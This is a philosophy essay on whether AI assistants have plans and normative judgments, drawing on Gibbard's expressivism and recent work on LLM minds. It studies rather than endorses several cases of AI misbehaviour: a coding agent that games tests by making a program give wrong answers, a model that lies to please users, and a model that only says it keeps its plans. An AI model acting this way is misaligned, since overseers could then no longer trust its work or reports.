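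However, Maya cannot simply decide what is true in this game. As long as the assistant keeps turning down July dates, saying that it plans on July would be a mistake even within the game. The fictionalist therefore relies on the same pattern as the interpretivist. They disagree about whether showing that pattern is enough to have a plan, which is the question the first premise raises.

### When a new wording changes the plan

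Suppose Maya had asked the assistant to "set up" the conference instead of "organize" it, and it had chosen September 20. Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of sensitivity to wording may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. For example, Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its internal states could classify each square of the board as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But Goldstein and Levinstein hold that attitudes also require stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether language models have them.

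Coding agents provide some of the best evidence that AI systems have plans, since these agents test their own work and try something else when a step fails. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. Users supply the agents' goals, the agents start each session without memories of earlier ones, and training leaves them with a mix of tendencies and no clear ranking of their goals.

The first two complications matter less for plans than for a lasting set of beliefs and desires. Even if Ruth's boss had sent her to her meeting, she would still have had a plan to drive there, and a plan for one afternoon need only last that afternoon. The patchwork is a bigger problem, because an agent with a plan has to keep its other tendencies from interfering.

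The timing of a change in wording also matters. If different first requests lead to different dates, but the assistant then keeps whichever date it chose, it resembles the driver who had equally good reasons to take either of two roads to San Francisco. His plan isn't unstable just because he might easily have picked the other road. But if the assistant has been working toward June 12 for two hours and starts booking halls for September when Maya writes "event" instead of "conference", it probably never had much of a plan. An experiment that rewords only the first request would not reveal this difference.

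Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, which fits an assistant that keeps its date once it has chosen one. Alternatively, a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain the varied outputs, some of which would then be lies. But this second reply doesn't show that the assistant has a plan for June 12, because it hasn't settled on that date if it would change it whenever that seemed likely to please someone.

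Cappelen and Dever discuss the related objection that chatbots make mistakes no reasoner would make. ChatGPT could solve the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a small boat. When they told it that the boat could hold everything at once, it gave the same solution, including the now unnecessary trips. They reply that eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and wander off in the middle of conversations, yet nobody doubts that children have beliefs and intentions.

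This is a good answer to the claim that bad planners have no plans, but instability is a different problem. An assistant that picked a new date every time someone rephrased a message could still have no plan, even if each date was excellent.

Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a model that is told about Lu, a professor of French history, and adds without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard. Even if the model is somewhat inconsistent, it can be useful to say that it believes this, because we can then predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If it contradicted itself about everything, no such prediction would work, and they say an interpretivist would then deny that it had any beliefs.

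### What would have the plan

That same morning, Maya's colleague Paul asks the company's model to organize the same conference, not knowing that Maya has already asked. In his conversation, the model settles on September 20. In a third conversation, someone has the model play a pirate captain who plans to steal a rival's ship.

If the model itself is the planner, it seems to have two plans for the conference that cannot both succeed, and it does nothing about the conflict. Across all its conversations, it does not consistently protect June 12 or any other date. But if the planner is whatever takes part in Maya's conversation, the pattern of protecting June 12 is easy to see. Whether there is a pattern therefore depends on what counts as the planner, but the answer in each case is still a matter of fact, just as traffic can in fact be heavy on one street and light in the city as a whole.

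Chalmers argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon quotes his definition of a thread as a series of running copies of the model, each of which receives the record of the conversation from the one before. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart, which is real even though machines all over the world help run it.

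Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting companion in such conversations is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his argument at length. He points out that a data center in Vancouver might process one step of a conversation and a data center in Virginia the next, with only the text connecting them. Keeling and Street reply that two copies of a model are duplicates, and that replacing a patient's doctor with one who had all the same memories and dispositions would not break any psychological continuity.

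This reply works well for plans. A second copy that reads Maya's conversation will compute the same internal states as the first copy would have, so even a plan the assistant never wrote down could survive a move to Virginia. It might not survive a switch to a different model, which could read the same text and form different internal states. Congdon imagines alternating between two models at every token and expects the result would still be coherent. If so, the two models could carry out a plan together, but only by relying on what the text contained or what both would infer from it.

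Keeling and Street attribute a mind to the character that appears in the conversation, usually the default assistant, rather than to the model or the hardware. They approach this through a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from her desire for order at court, but he can predict it equally well from Roberta's ideas about the queen and her wish to keep the game going. These also explain what happens when someone breaks character. Since the players' minds explain everything that adding minds for the queen and the bard would explain, the queen doesn't have a mind of her own.

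Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different because there is no one like Roberta behind it. They cite research in which models, outside the usual exchange between user and assistant, behaved like plain text predictors and produced output that made no psychological sense. If the model has no psychology of its own, the character's beliefs and desires are not part of a larger performance. They conclude that such characters plausibly have minds on Dennett's view of real patterns.

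They contrast these characters with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If the man's brother joined him and they separately guessed what Wilson would do next, nothing about the ball would make their guesses agree. But two users who disagree about whether an assistant will refuse a request can find out who was right.

The philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026) distinguishes three frameworks, which treat chatbots as mindless machines, mere role-players or minimal cognitive agents. Keeling and Street combine all three by treating the model as a mindless machine and the character as both a role and an agent.

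Keeling and Street's argument depends on there being no player behind the character. If researchers found that a model had goals of its own and played the assistant to achieve them, the assistant would be more like Roberta's queen. Keeling and Street also exclude characters that are too thin. If someone types "You are a pirate" and gets a few stock phrases, we can predict the phrases without supposing that the pirate wants anything. A character can survive gradual drift, but a sudden jailbreak (a prompt that makes the model abandon its usual restraints) may replace it with another.

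| Possible planner | Does it protect June 12? |
|---|---|
| The model, across all its conversations | No. In Paul's conversation it protects September 20. |
| One computer that runs the model | Perhaps not. It may process only one of Maya's messages. |
| The thread of Maya's conversation | Yes, once it has settled on the date. |
| The character in Maya's conversation | Yes, unless another character replaces it. |

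The experiments on rhymes and code also support looking at single conversations, because the internal states examined in them exist only while a model is processing a particular text.

### Facts that behavior leaves out

The third premise is that only behavior could make one description correct. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) compares two versions of the task of interpreting a stranger. Davidson's interpreter has only the stranger's behavior as evidence. David Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes and desires. If the third premise is true, most of what Lewis's interpreter knows is irrelevant.

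For language models, Lewis's version is not far-fetched. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that researchers have perfect access to what happens inside these systems, but not to what happens inside people's heads. They therefore expect it to become clearer whether language models have attitudes in the representationalist's sense.

But finding the right concept inside a model is not enough to tell what the system plans. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even when we know the complete thought, we may not know the system's attitude toward it. If Maya's assistant represents that the conference is on June 12, this might be a goal, a belief it got from someone's email, or a supposition it is trying out. Chalmers wants researchers to build systems that would log an AI system's attitudes over time.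 He notes that researchers have so far focused little on attitudes, except sometimes belief and knowledge.

Direction of fit suggests a way to tell a plan from a belief. Suppose the hall emails an assistant to confirm the conference for June 19. If the assistant only believed that the conference was on June 12, it should revise that belief, but if it planned to hold the conference on June 12, it should ask the hall to correct the booking. Researchers could then alter the internal state that represents June 12 and see whether the letters to the hall, the caterers and the speakers all changed together.

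Lederman and Mahowald doubt that such discoveries would undermine an interpretivist's case, just as neuroscience doesn't show that people have no beliefs. An interpretivist can therefore keep the third premise, but she then has to say that behavior settles the question, and the behavior in Maya's conversation contains the pattern. Someone who thinks plans require a particular kind of internal cause has to reject the third premise. Neither has to conclude that there is no fact about the assistant's plan.

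### When only some cases are indeterminate

The argument does succeed in some cases. A coding agent that keeps editing a program until it passes its tests might plan to fix the program, or only to get it through the tests. If the tests are good, both descriptions predict the same edits. An engineer could find out more by adding a test that passes only if the program gives a wrong answer. An agent that plans to fix the program should report the bad test, while one that plans only to pass should make the program give the wrong answer.

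However, the agent might do each about half the time, with nothing in its internal states or instructions to explain the difference. Then there might be no fact about which of the two plans it has. It could still be a fact that the agent plans to finish this file before starting the next and has no plan to rewrite the whole program in another language. The indeterminacy would be limited to the choice between those two plans, and the engineer would have needed the test to discover it.

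A different kind of indeterminacy would come from the word "plan" itself. Goldstein and Levinstein mention but do not pursue the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that nothing determines how our existing concepts apply to them. People could then make new concepts, such as the "generalized propositional attitudes" Chalmers proposes. In this sense, even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. We can choose whether to use such a word, but once we have fixed its meaning, we cannot choose which systems it applies to.

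### Descriptions that shape what they describe

Describing people's plans can also change how they behave. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that when we ascribe attitudes to one another, we regulate one another's behavior as well as predict it. A child who hears "but you said you would feed the cat" is learning to do what she says she will do. Adults who announce a plan try to live up to it, partly because other people will hold them to it. On this view, people are predictable as planners partly because they work to meet these expectations.

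This makes plans depend on interpreters, but not in the way the argument concludes. If a tennis coach keeps telling a nervous player that she is calm under pressure, she may become calm. Her calm then depends on the coach because the coach helped cause it. That doesn't make her calm only from the coach's point of view; a spectator who thinks she is still nervous is mistaken.

Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI systems. Developers also train the default assistant to fit a detailed description of its character, as Keeling and Street note. Suppose that description says the assistant keeps to its plans unless it finds a good reason to change them. The description might be false when someone writes it and true after training.

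On the other hand, training might only teach the model to *say* that it keeps to its plans. Maya's assistant could promise her this and still move the conference to September when she changed a word. A model's statements about its own plans are therefore weak evidence when its developers have trained it on such statements. Researchers could test whether a description changes behavior by training one copy of a model on a text that describes it as keeping to its plans, and another on a text that describes it as reconsidering everything at each step. They could then give both copies Maya's job and reword her messages halfway through. If only the first copy kept its date, the description would have changed how the model acts, not just how it talks about itself.

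This kind of training differs from what McGeer describes in people. When a colleague reminds Ruth that she promised him a lift, she understands the reminder and changes what she was about to do. Training changes a model's parameters whether or not the model can recognize that the description is about it. A message within the conversation is closer to a reminder. If the assistant drafts a letter with the wrong date, Maya can write "you said June 12", and it can correct the letter. If it then caught the same mistake in later letters without her help, she would have better reason to think the plan was its own.

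## Normative judgment as a state of planning

Planning expressivists cannot treat normative judgments as tendencies to act, because people often tend to do what they think they ought not to do. Gibbard dealt with this problem in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) by describing normative judgments as states of accepting norms. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he described them as plans.

### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

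One of Gibbard's examples in the 1990 book comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Milgram told volunteers to give a man in another room an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In the experiment Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts, even though the man had pounded on the wall and then stopped answering. Many of them sweated and trembled as they did it.

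Gibbard says these volunteers accepted a norm against hurting people and thought it mattered more than cooperating with the experimenter, but were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation. Someone who looked only at their behavior might instead conclude that they thought they ought to obey. A norm can have a person in its grip without the person thinking or saying anything, whereas Gibbard ties accepting a norm to discussion. People discuss what to do in situations they are not currently facing, press one another to be consistent, and are moved to some extent by the positions they end up taking. To accept a norm is, roughly, to be in the state that would lead one to avow it in a free discussion of this kind.

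A dispositionalist can describe the volunteer as having two sets of tendencies, one to obey and another to say that obeying is wrong. Gibbard also needs a psychological state that produces the second set and counts as the volunteer's judgment. He treats the existence of this state as an empirical hypothesis. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), he concedes that standard psychology does not include such a state, so a reasonable person may have to bet against it. The philosopher Simon Blackburn tries to do without the state, using only ordinary feelings and our awareness of how they look to other people. Gibbard objects that these cannot pick out the judgment that a feeling is unwarranted. For example, people are not always ashamed of the feelings they consider unwarranted.

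### Habits that differ and plans that disagree

Gibbard's other reason for needing plans is that people disagree about what to do, and opposite tendencies alone don't amount to disagreement. Vera always salts her soup before she tastes it, and Otto always tastes his first. Neither has ever thought about it. Their habits are opposed, but they don't disagree about anything.

When the subject comes up one evening, Vera concludes that salting first is the thing to do, and Otto concludes that tasting first is. They go on eating as before, but now they seem to disagree. If each had decided only what to do with their own soup, they would still merely differ, like two people with different vacation plans. But on Gibbard's theory, Vera's conclusion includes a plan to salt first in the case of being Otto, with his soup and his palate. Otto plans to taste first in that same case, so their plans conflict.

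*Deciding for Others* (Ayars 2022) argues that this still isn't disagreement, because Vera's plan is about what she is to do if she is Otto, and Otto's is about what he is to do. Ayars compares one person who says "I'm happy" with another who says "I'm not." Nobody could truthfully say both at once, but the two speakers don't contradict each other.

Gibbard can reply by starting with one person at two times. Suppose Vera stops salting first. If salting was only a habit, she can lose it without thinking she was wrong to do it, but if it was a plan, she may now reject what she once accepted for the same meals. People could hardly make plans and stick to them if their later thoughts could not agree or disagree with their earlier ones. Gibbard says the same of two people who talk things over. But he does not derive disagreement in plan from anything more basic. "It's a thieving world, and I'm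 no worse than the others," he writes, pointing out that his opponents start from an unexplained notion of truth.

This reply is convincing for Vera and her earlier self. Extending it to Vera and Otto requires a further assumption that someone who thinks their plans merely differ need not accept.

### Hyperplans and the word "not"

To show that plans can have a logic, Gibbard imagines plans that cover every situation. Yalcin's *Modeling with Hyperplans* (2022) sets out the formal version. A situation c consists of a possible world, a person in it, and a time at which that person has a choice. O(c) is the set of options in that situation. A hyperplan h is a function that selects a non-empty subset h(c) of O(c) for every situation c, and the options in h(c) are the ones it permits. A hyperplan has the form of a policy, except that it covers everyone's choices and can permit several options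 at once.

Suppose Lena finds a wallet and can either return it or keep it. A hyperplan can treat her situation in three ways.

| What the hyperplan permits | Lena ought to return it | Lena is permitted to keep it | Lena ought to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only returning it | Yes | No | No |
| Only keeping it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Either | No | Yes | No |

Lena ought to take an option if it is the only one permitted. "It is not the case that Lena ought to return it" holds in the second and third rows, where she is permitted to keep the wallet. "Lena ought *not* to return it" holds only in the second. An expressivist who explained judgments only as having or lacking a plan would have trouble distinguishing these two. Someone who lacks a plan to return the wallet may think that either choice is fine, or may be undecided. In Gibbard's model, someone who thinks either choice is fine has ruled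 out the top two rows, while someone who is undecided has ruled out none.

Normative judgments also combine with beliefs about the facts, so Gibbard pairs each situation with each hyperplan. Yalcin calls such a pair a fact-plan alternative. A person's state of mind is the set of pairs they have not ruled out. Suppose Lena hasn't opened the wallet and doesn't know whether there is an address inside. That makes two situations with three possible treatments each, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 hyperplans and 2 × 9 = 18 pairs. If she judges that she ought to return the wallet if there is an address, she rules out the six pairs in which there is an address and the hyperplan permits keeping the wallet in that case, which leaves twelve. When she looks inside and finds an address, she rules out the nine pairs without one. In the remaining three, returning the wallet is the only permitted option. She has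 drawn a valid conclusion from a belief and a normative judgment, although on this theory no normative fact makes the conclusion true.

No real person's state of mind leaves just one pair open. Gibbard calls the idealized state that does a hyperstate. In *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, Morton describes it as a consistent extension of a person's present state of mind, with a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. Someone is committed to a claim if she would accept it in every hyperstate she could reach without changing her mind. So as soon as Lena sees the address, she is committed to returning the wallet, even if she takes a minute to draw the conclusion.

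### When plans and judgments come apart

In Yalcin's example, he decides to walk to a couch and starts with his left foot. He planned to step with the left, but he didn't think he ought to, since the right would have done just as well. Ayars notes that Bratman raised this as a general problem for Gibbard, who has to explain which plans are normative judgments. Gibbard answers that choosing an option out of indifference differs from rejecting the alternatives. Yalcin accepts the difference but says that describing him takes two states, one that permits either foot and one in which he has settled on the left. A single set of fact-plan alternatives cannot represent both.

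Someone can also seem to think that she ought to defy a bully and then not do it. In 2003, Gibbard said that such a person is of more than one mind, and the part of her that gave in did not accept that she ought to defy him. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, no longer insists on this. He says that thinking an act warranted involves, among other things, a strong tendency to do it, and that believing one ought to do a thing while deciding otherwise is contradictory. This leaves room for weakness of will, because a person can be in a contradictory state. It also brings the theory closer to its rivals. Gibbard remarks that a non-naturalist, who thinks normative concepts cannot be defined in scientific terms, could accept the result.

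Philip Pettit responded to *Thinking How to Live* in 2006 with a cognitivist reading, on which normative judgments are beliefs. A cognitivist can say that the person who gave in to the bully believed she ought to defy him but never formed the plan. This is simpler than dividing her mind, and it still allows the belief to lead to a plan when all goes well. But a cognitivist has to answer two questions that Gibbard's theory was meant to avoid: what the belief is about, and why it, unlike a belief about the weather, should put pressure on anyone to act.

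Yalcin himself proposes to keep the hyperplans but drop the claim that normative judgment is planning. Possible worlds can represent both what someone believes and what she imagines, though believing and imagining are different states. Similarly, he thinks, hyperplans can represent both plans and normative judgments. He remains an expressivist because he asks what Holmes's mind is like when Holmes *thinks* he ought to pack, not what the world is like when Holmes ought to pack, and he answers without mentioning normative facts. If Yalcin is right, something could have plans without making any normative judgments, and we could not tell from a hyperplan that fitted its state of mind whether it had a plan or a normative judgment.

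Yalcin also changes the mathematics of Gibbard's model. Suppose Holmes thinks he ought to pack if he might still catch his train, but not if it is too late. At first he thinks he might catch it, so he thinks he ought to pack. Then he learns that it is too late. He has only gained information, and his view about when to pack hasn't changed. In Gibbard's model, gaining information means ruling out pairs of a possible situation and a hyperplan. But packing was required in every pair left open at the start, so ruling some out cannot produce the judgment that Holmes needn't pack. Yalcin solves this by applying each hyperplan to everything Holmes believes at once, instead of to one possible situation at a time.

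Gibbard's defenders can object that Yalcin has given up the theory's main attraction, which was to explain the practical force of "ought" by identifying normative judgment with a state that already has that force. Yalcin compares his position with decision theory, which usefully describes belief and preference without reducing either to anything else. That is a fair defense of the model, but it leaves the connection between judging and acting unexplained.

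### Planning to be Caesar, and planning to be a country

On Gibbard's theory, to judge what someone else ought to do is to plan what to do in the case of being that person. Gibbard uses the example of Brutus to show that this differs from wanting the person to act that way. Brutus wanted Caesar to go to the Senate on the Ides of March, because he meant to kill him there, but he could still have thought that Caesar ought to stay at home. That judgment would be a plan to stay at home in the case of being Caesar that morning. Similarly, someone today who thinks that Caesar was wrong to cross the Rubicon has a plan not to cross it in the case of being Caesar on the riverbank.

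She probably has some general views about starting civil wars and can apply them to Caesar when someone asks, without having a separate plan for his case. Similarly, Schwitzgebel's Cynthia doesn't have a separate representation for each of her billion beliefs about beer. Gibbard calls such thinking a rehearsal for life, which people may have come to enjoy for its own sake. Ayars doubts that our ancestors gained much by rehearsing for situations they were certain never to face.

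A plan for being Caesar also does very little of what Bratman says plans do. When Ruth planned to drive to her meeting, she looked for a route and kept the car free. The plan not to cross the Rubicon doesn't lead anyone to look for means or turn down other engagements. It affects what the person says, which other judgments she will accept alongside it, and perhaps what she chooses if she ever faces a similar decision. So even if it belongs in the same logical system as Ruth's plan, it may be a different kind of psychological state.

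In *Expressivism and collectives*, Ridge (2018) argues that some of the plans Gibbard needs are impossible. People often make judgments about what a country or a company ought to do, such as that the United States ought not to have invaded Iraq in 2003. On Gibbard's theory, this last judgment is a plan for what to do if one is in exactly the circumstances of the United States, which include being a country.

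Ridge's argument relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state's functional role makes it the kind of state it is. Typically, people who intend to do something believe that they intend to do it, and would try to do it if they believed the time had come. But a man who thinks that the United States should have gone to war with Germany in 1940 doesn't believe that he has any plans for being the United States. If he believed he was the United States in 1940, he would be deluded, and we couldn't predict what he would try to do.

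The same argument need not rule out plans for being Caesar or Superman. Gibbard has said that he means epistemic possibility. However certain he is that he is not Caesar, it remains just conceivable that he is. Ridge accepts this for Superman, since someone could in principle wake up, find that his whole life had been a dream, and discover that he was Superman. But nobody could wake up as a country, because there is nothing it is like to be one.

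Ridge considers several ways out:

- **Give up functionalism.** This would be awkward for Gibbard, who has described expressivism as a form of it.
- **Treat judgments about countries as judgments about officials.** But Jones can think that the United States should pass a gas tax and also that his own senator, who promised to oppose new taxes, should vote against it.
- **Treat them as plans within a game of make-believe.** But a father who plays Darth Vader with his son may plan, in the game, to destroy a planet, without judging that anyone in Vader's position ought to.
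- **Plan to bring it about that the country acts.** But a chess player can judge that her opponent ought to move his knight without having any reason to tell him so.

Ridge's solution divides each normative judgment into two parts. One is a high-level intention to reject certain standards for deciding what to do and to act only as the remaining standards allow. The other is an ordinary belief about what those remaining standards require. Jones can then believe that every standard he still accepts requires the United States to pass a gas tax, without planning what to do if he were the United States. Ridge admits that this works less smoothly when the reasons involved could apply only to groups.

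He also admits that he has no conclusive argument that plans for being a country are impossible. But he argues that even if these plans were possible, people's judgments about countries would only by luck match what they would do under such delusions. This is a serious problem for the claim that the judgments *are* the plans. His solution has a drawback too, because a belief now fills much of the role that Gibbard gave to planning.

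### Deciding for someone else

Ayars keeps the view that normative judgments are plans but changes whose actions the plans concern. On her view, judging that Mary should leave her marriage is deciding that Mary leave. Someone who judges that Mary needn't leave has made a decision that permits her to stay. Both decisions are about Mary, so they conflict directly, and neither judge has to imagine being her. This also seems to answer Ridge's objection, although Ayars does not make the point, since Jones could decide that the United States pass a gas tax without planning what to do if Jones were the United States.

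Ayars uses an example of two friends at a restaurant to show how one person can make a decision for another. One knows the menu better, and the other asks her what to order. She thinks about his tastes and budget and says, "You should get the burrito." If all goes well, he orders it, and her decision serves the same purpose his own would have. If only one burrito is left and she then orders it for herself, he can reasonably complain. Her decision for him has to be consistent with her decision for herself, just as her own plans have to be consistent with one another.

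Ayars has in mind a decision, a state that ends deliberation and then normally leads to an intention in the person who is to act. Because a decision differs from an ordinary intention, someone can decide that a stranger leave her marriage without being moved to help her do it. The distinction also lets Ayars deal with arbitrary choices, since a shopper can decide in favor of every dress on a rack and then pick one by forming an intention.

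In *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, Shea objects to the requirement that all these decisions fit together. Suppose Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt this weekend but will take a luxury trip instead. Her nursing home allows only one visitor. Bob should visit, and since he won't, his sister Ann should. These judgments make sense together, yet Bob and Ann cannot both visit, so on Ayars's view anyone who makes both judgments has made incompatible decisions. Saying that Ann should visit only *if* Bob doesn't would not help, because once it is clear that he won't, she simply should, and he is still wrong not to.

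Gibbard avoids this problem because a plan for being Bob and a plan for being Ann are plans for different situations. But Shea has another case, which involves only one person. Claire ought to visit her uncle in the hospital. Whenever she tries, she ends up at the spa next door, though she could resist it. If she stays at home, she will call him, which is better than nothing, but she cannot both call and visit. Some moral philosophers, called actualists, conclude that she should visit and also that she should stay at home and call. Others, called possibilists, consider only the best course open to her and conclude only that she should visit. If judgments are plans, the actualists have two plans for Claire that cannot both succeed, and their position is incoherent. They may be mistaken, but it is surprising that a theory of what "ought" means should settle whether they are.

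### Whether claims about meaning are normative

In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), Gibbard extended his approach to claims about what people mean and think. He had set out the main idea in the 2009 talk, beginning with a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. The puzzle is what makes it true that a woman who uses the plus sign means addition. Her disposition to give the sum is not enough, because she has dispositions for only finitely many numbers, and another operation, which Kripke calls quaddition, gives the same answers as addition for all of those numbers and different answers elsewhere. She is also disposed to make some mistakes. Kripke suggests that the link between meaning and use is normative, in that if she means addition, she *should* answer with the sum.

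Gibbard tries out the idea that meaning is itself a normative concept. On this view, every word has a pattern of use, which consists in which sentences containing it a speaker ought to accept given various kinds of evidence. Pierre's word "chien" means *dog* if its pattern for him matches the pattern of "dog" for an English speaker. Since judgments about what one ought to do are plans, interpreting Pierre partly means planning which French sentences to accept if one were Pierre, with all his linguistic habits.

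Gibbard's hardest example is the word "mass". Physicists before Einstein held that force equals mass times acceleration, and also that force equals the rate of change of momentum. These are equivalent as long as mass is constant. In the version of Einstein's theory that Gibbard uses, mass increases with speed, and only the second formula holds. If a French physicist in 1880 used "masse" to mean the quantity that increases, then on seeing Einstein's evidence he ought to say that "masse" isn't constant, whereas if he meant the mass of a body at rest, he ought to say that it is. He might have been too confused to say either consistently. Quine thought there might be no fact about what such a person meant. Gibbard thinks there is what he calls a quasi-fact. People who agree about all of the physicist's dispositions can still disagree about this quasi-fact, because they disagree about which sentences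 he ought to accept.

Dispositions still matter a great deal on this view. Pierre's word means what it does because of how he is disposed to use it, much as an umbrella is worth taking because it is raining. But Gibbard denies that the dispositions settle the meaning without a further judgment about what Pierre ought to accept.

### Interpreting a plan by planning

Suppose the man who has decided to leave at noon lives in a town that, at ten o'clock that day, moves its clocks forward an hour for the first time and without warning. He never thought about whether he planned to leave at twelve by the new time or the old, and his answer changes with how his colleagues put the question. Two of them know everything about his dispositions. One says he planned to leave when the clocks showed twelve, and the other says he planned to leave three hours after he sat down at nine. If Gibbard is right,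 they disagree about what the man ought to accept, given his dispositions, so each is expressing a plan for the case of being him.

This gives "interpretive" a sense it did not have for Davidson or Dennett, who hold that an interpreter has to assume the man is largely rational. On Gibbard's view, the interpretation is itself a normative judgment and partly expresses the interpreter's own plans. This doesn't imply that the man's plan changes with whoever describes it, since the colleagues plan for the same case and each thinks the other is wrong. But no neutral description of the man would let a third person work out which colleague is right without taking a position on what the man ought to accept.

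The view applies most clearly to the plan's content. Whether the man is in a state that controls his conduct, resists reconsideration and rules out a meeting at 12:15 seems to be a psychological question. Two people could agree that he is in such a state and disagree only about what time he plans to leave.

Gibbard's account may seem circular, because he explains "ought" in terms of plans and the content of plans in terms of "ought". As a pair of definitions, this would be useless to anyone who understood neither, but Gibbard is describing what people do when they make normative judgments, not defining terms. He accepts that his description is itself a normative judgment, namely a plan for how to use the word "ought". The description therefore applies to itself, which is no more a flaw than it is in a grammar of English written in English.

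It also does not start an endless regress. A colleague who says that the man has a certain plan must do some planning, and so must a third person who describes the colleague. But the man can plan to leave without anyone describing him. A regress would arise only if planning required someone else to have interpreted the planner first.

So the account applies to itself and need not be viciously circular, but it cannot serve as an independent test of what someone is planning. A simpler alternative comes from Paul Horwich, from whom Gibbard takes much of his account of meaning. Horwich thinks that meaning is a natural fact about how people use words. If he can explain mistakes and quaddition in those terms, the two colleagues either disagree about a matter of fact or do not disagree at all.

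## Attributing normative judgments to AI systems

Irene manages an apartment building and uses an AI agent to maintain its files. Three days before a safety inspection, she asks the agent to delete all tenant complaints about the boiler. The agent does not delete them. It writes, "I ought not to do this," and offers to help her arrange a repair.

There are three ways to doubt that the agent has judged it wrong to delete the complaints. The agent's sentence might be meaningless. It might be meaningful but express no state of the agent, as when an actor says the same words on stage. Or it might express a state that isn't a normative judgment. A clerk who said it might mean only that the company handbook forbids deleting records, and have no opinion about whether anyone should follow the handbook. Even if the sentence is meaningless, the agent might still have made the judgment, since people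 often judge things without saying so.

### Whether the sentence means anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions. If Sita says that there is something in the boot, she may be talking about footwear or about part of a car, depending on which she intends. "I ought not to do this" is even more ambiguous. "Ought" could concern morality, the law or the agent's instructions, and "this" could refer to deleting these complaints or deleting anything at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to every word, because any string of marks could have meant something else in another language.

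They don't require Sita to think about any of this. An implicit intention is enough, and she has one if her thought about the car explains why she says "boot". They deny that language models have even implicit intentions of this kind. A model's tokens often don't match the meaningful parts of words, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means an animal or sports equipment. Training also rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so they conclude that any intentions it has are about tokens.

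The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the word has the same representation only at the start. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the model's layers then revise a word's hidden state based on the words before it, so "bat" can have a different representation after a paragraph about cricket than after one about caves. The point about training isn't decisive either. Natural selection favored leaving descendants, yet people intend many other things.

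Other critics deny that the intentions are necessary. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, but Lucy has still said something about Peano, because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. Language models pick up words from people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person is no longer using the name to talk about the emperor, so borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do.

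Conceptual role semantics holds that a word's meaning depends on its part in reasoning and in guiding action. It suits "ought" better than a causal theory of meaning does, because "ought" is not a name and, according to expressivists, doesn't stand for anything a speaker could be causally connected to. Piantadosi and Hill used conceptual role semantics to argue that some of what language models write is meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as the word "and" without meaning anything by it. This objection has less force against "ought" in an agent's output. If the agent's use of the word regularly correlates with what it does and refuses to do, the word's role includes more than its relations to other symbols.

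If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are nevertheless right, Irene gives the sentence an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, as she might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out words. An expressivist could then no longer say that the sentence expresses a plan, but could still look for a plan behind the refusal. If they are wrong, the agent may have used meaningful English and still expressed nothing, like a man who says "I ought to visit my aunt" just to impress his wife. Cognitivists face this problem too. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that cognitivists and non-cognitivists both rely on mental states to explain what kind of speech act a moral judgment is, so neither can deal with an AI system's statements by classifying the sentence alone.

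### What four theories imply about the refusal

For a narrow dispositionalist, one refusal and one sentence are a small part of the relevant dispositional profile. Someone who thinks the complaints ought to stay would also object if Irene started deleting them herself, would decline to write a program that did it for her, and could say what was wrong with deleting them. On this view, an agent with enough of these tendencies makes the judgment, whether or not it feels anything. An agent that deletes the complaints as soon as Irene calls the job "tidying up" is an in-between case at best.

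An interpretivist looks for the hypothesis that best predicts the agent's behavior. The agent may think it ought not to help hide the complaints, or it may just turn down requests in which "delete" occurs near "inspection". Both hypotheses fit what has happened so far. Irene could test them by asking the agent to delete duplicates of the complaints, and then to move the originals to a folder that empties itself every night. An agent that objected to hiding complaints would delete the duplicates and refuse to move the originals, while one reacting to the word "delete" might do the opposite.

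On Bratman's theory, the agent may have formed an intention to leave the complaints alone. If so, it should keep them when Irene asks it the next day to free up disk space, and it shouldn't reopen the question just because she repeats her request. Researchers could look for a single internal state that produces both tendencies. If the agent deleted the complaints while clearing the disk, it probably never had the intention. But passing all these tests would show only that the agent intends to keep the files. An agent can intend to do something without thinking that it ought to, as Yalcin did when he intended to step off with his left foot.

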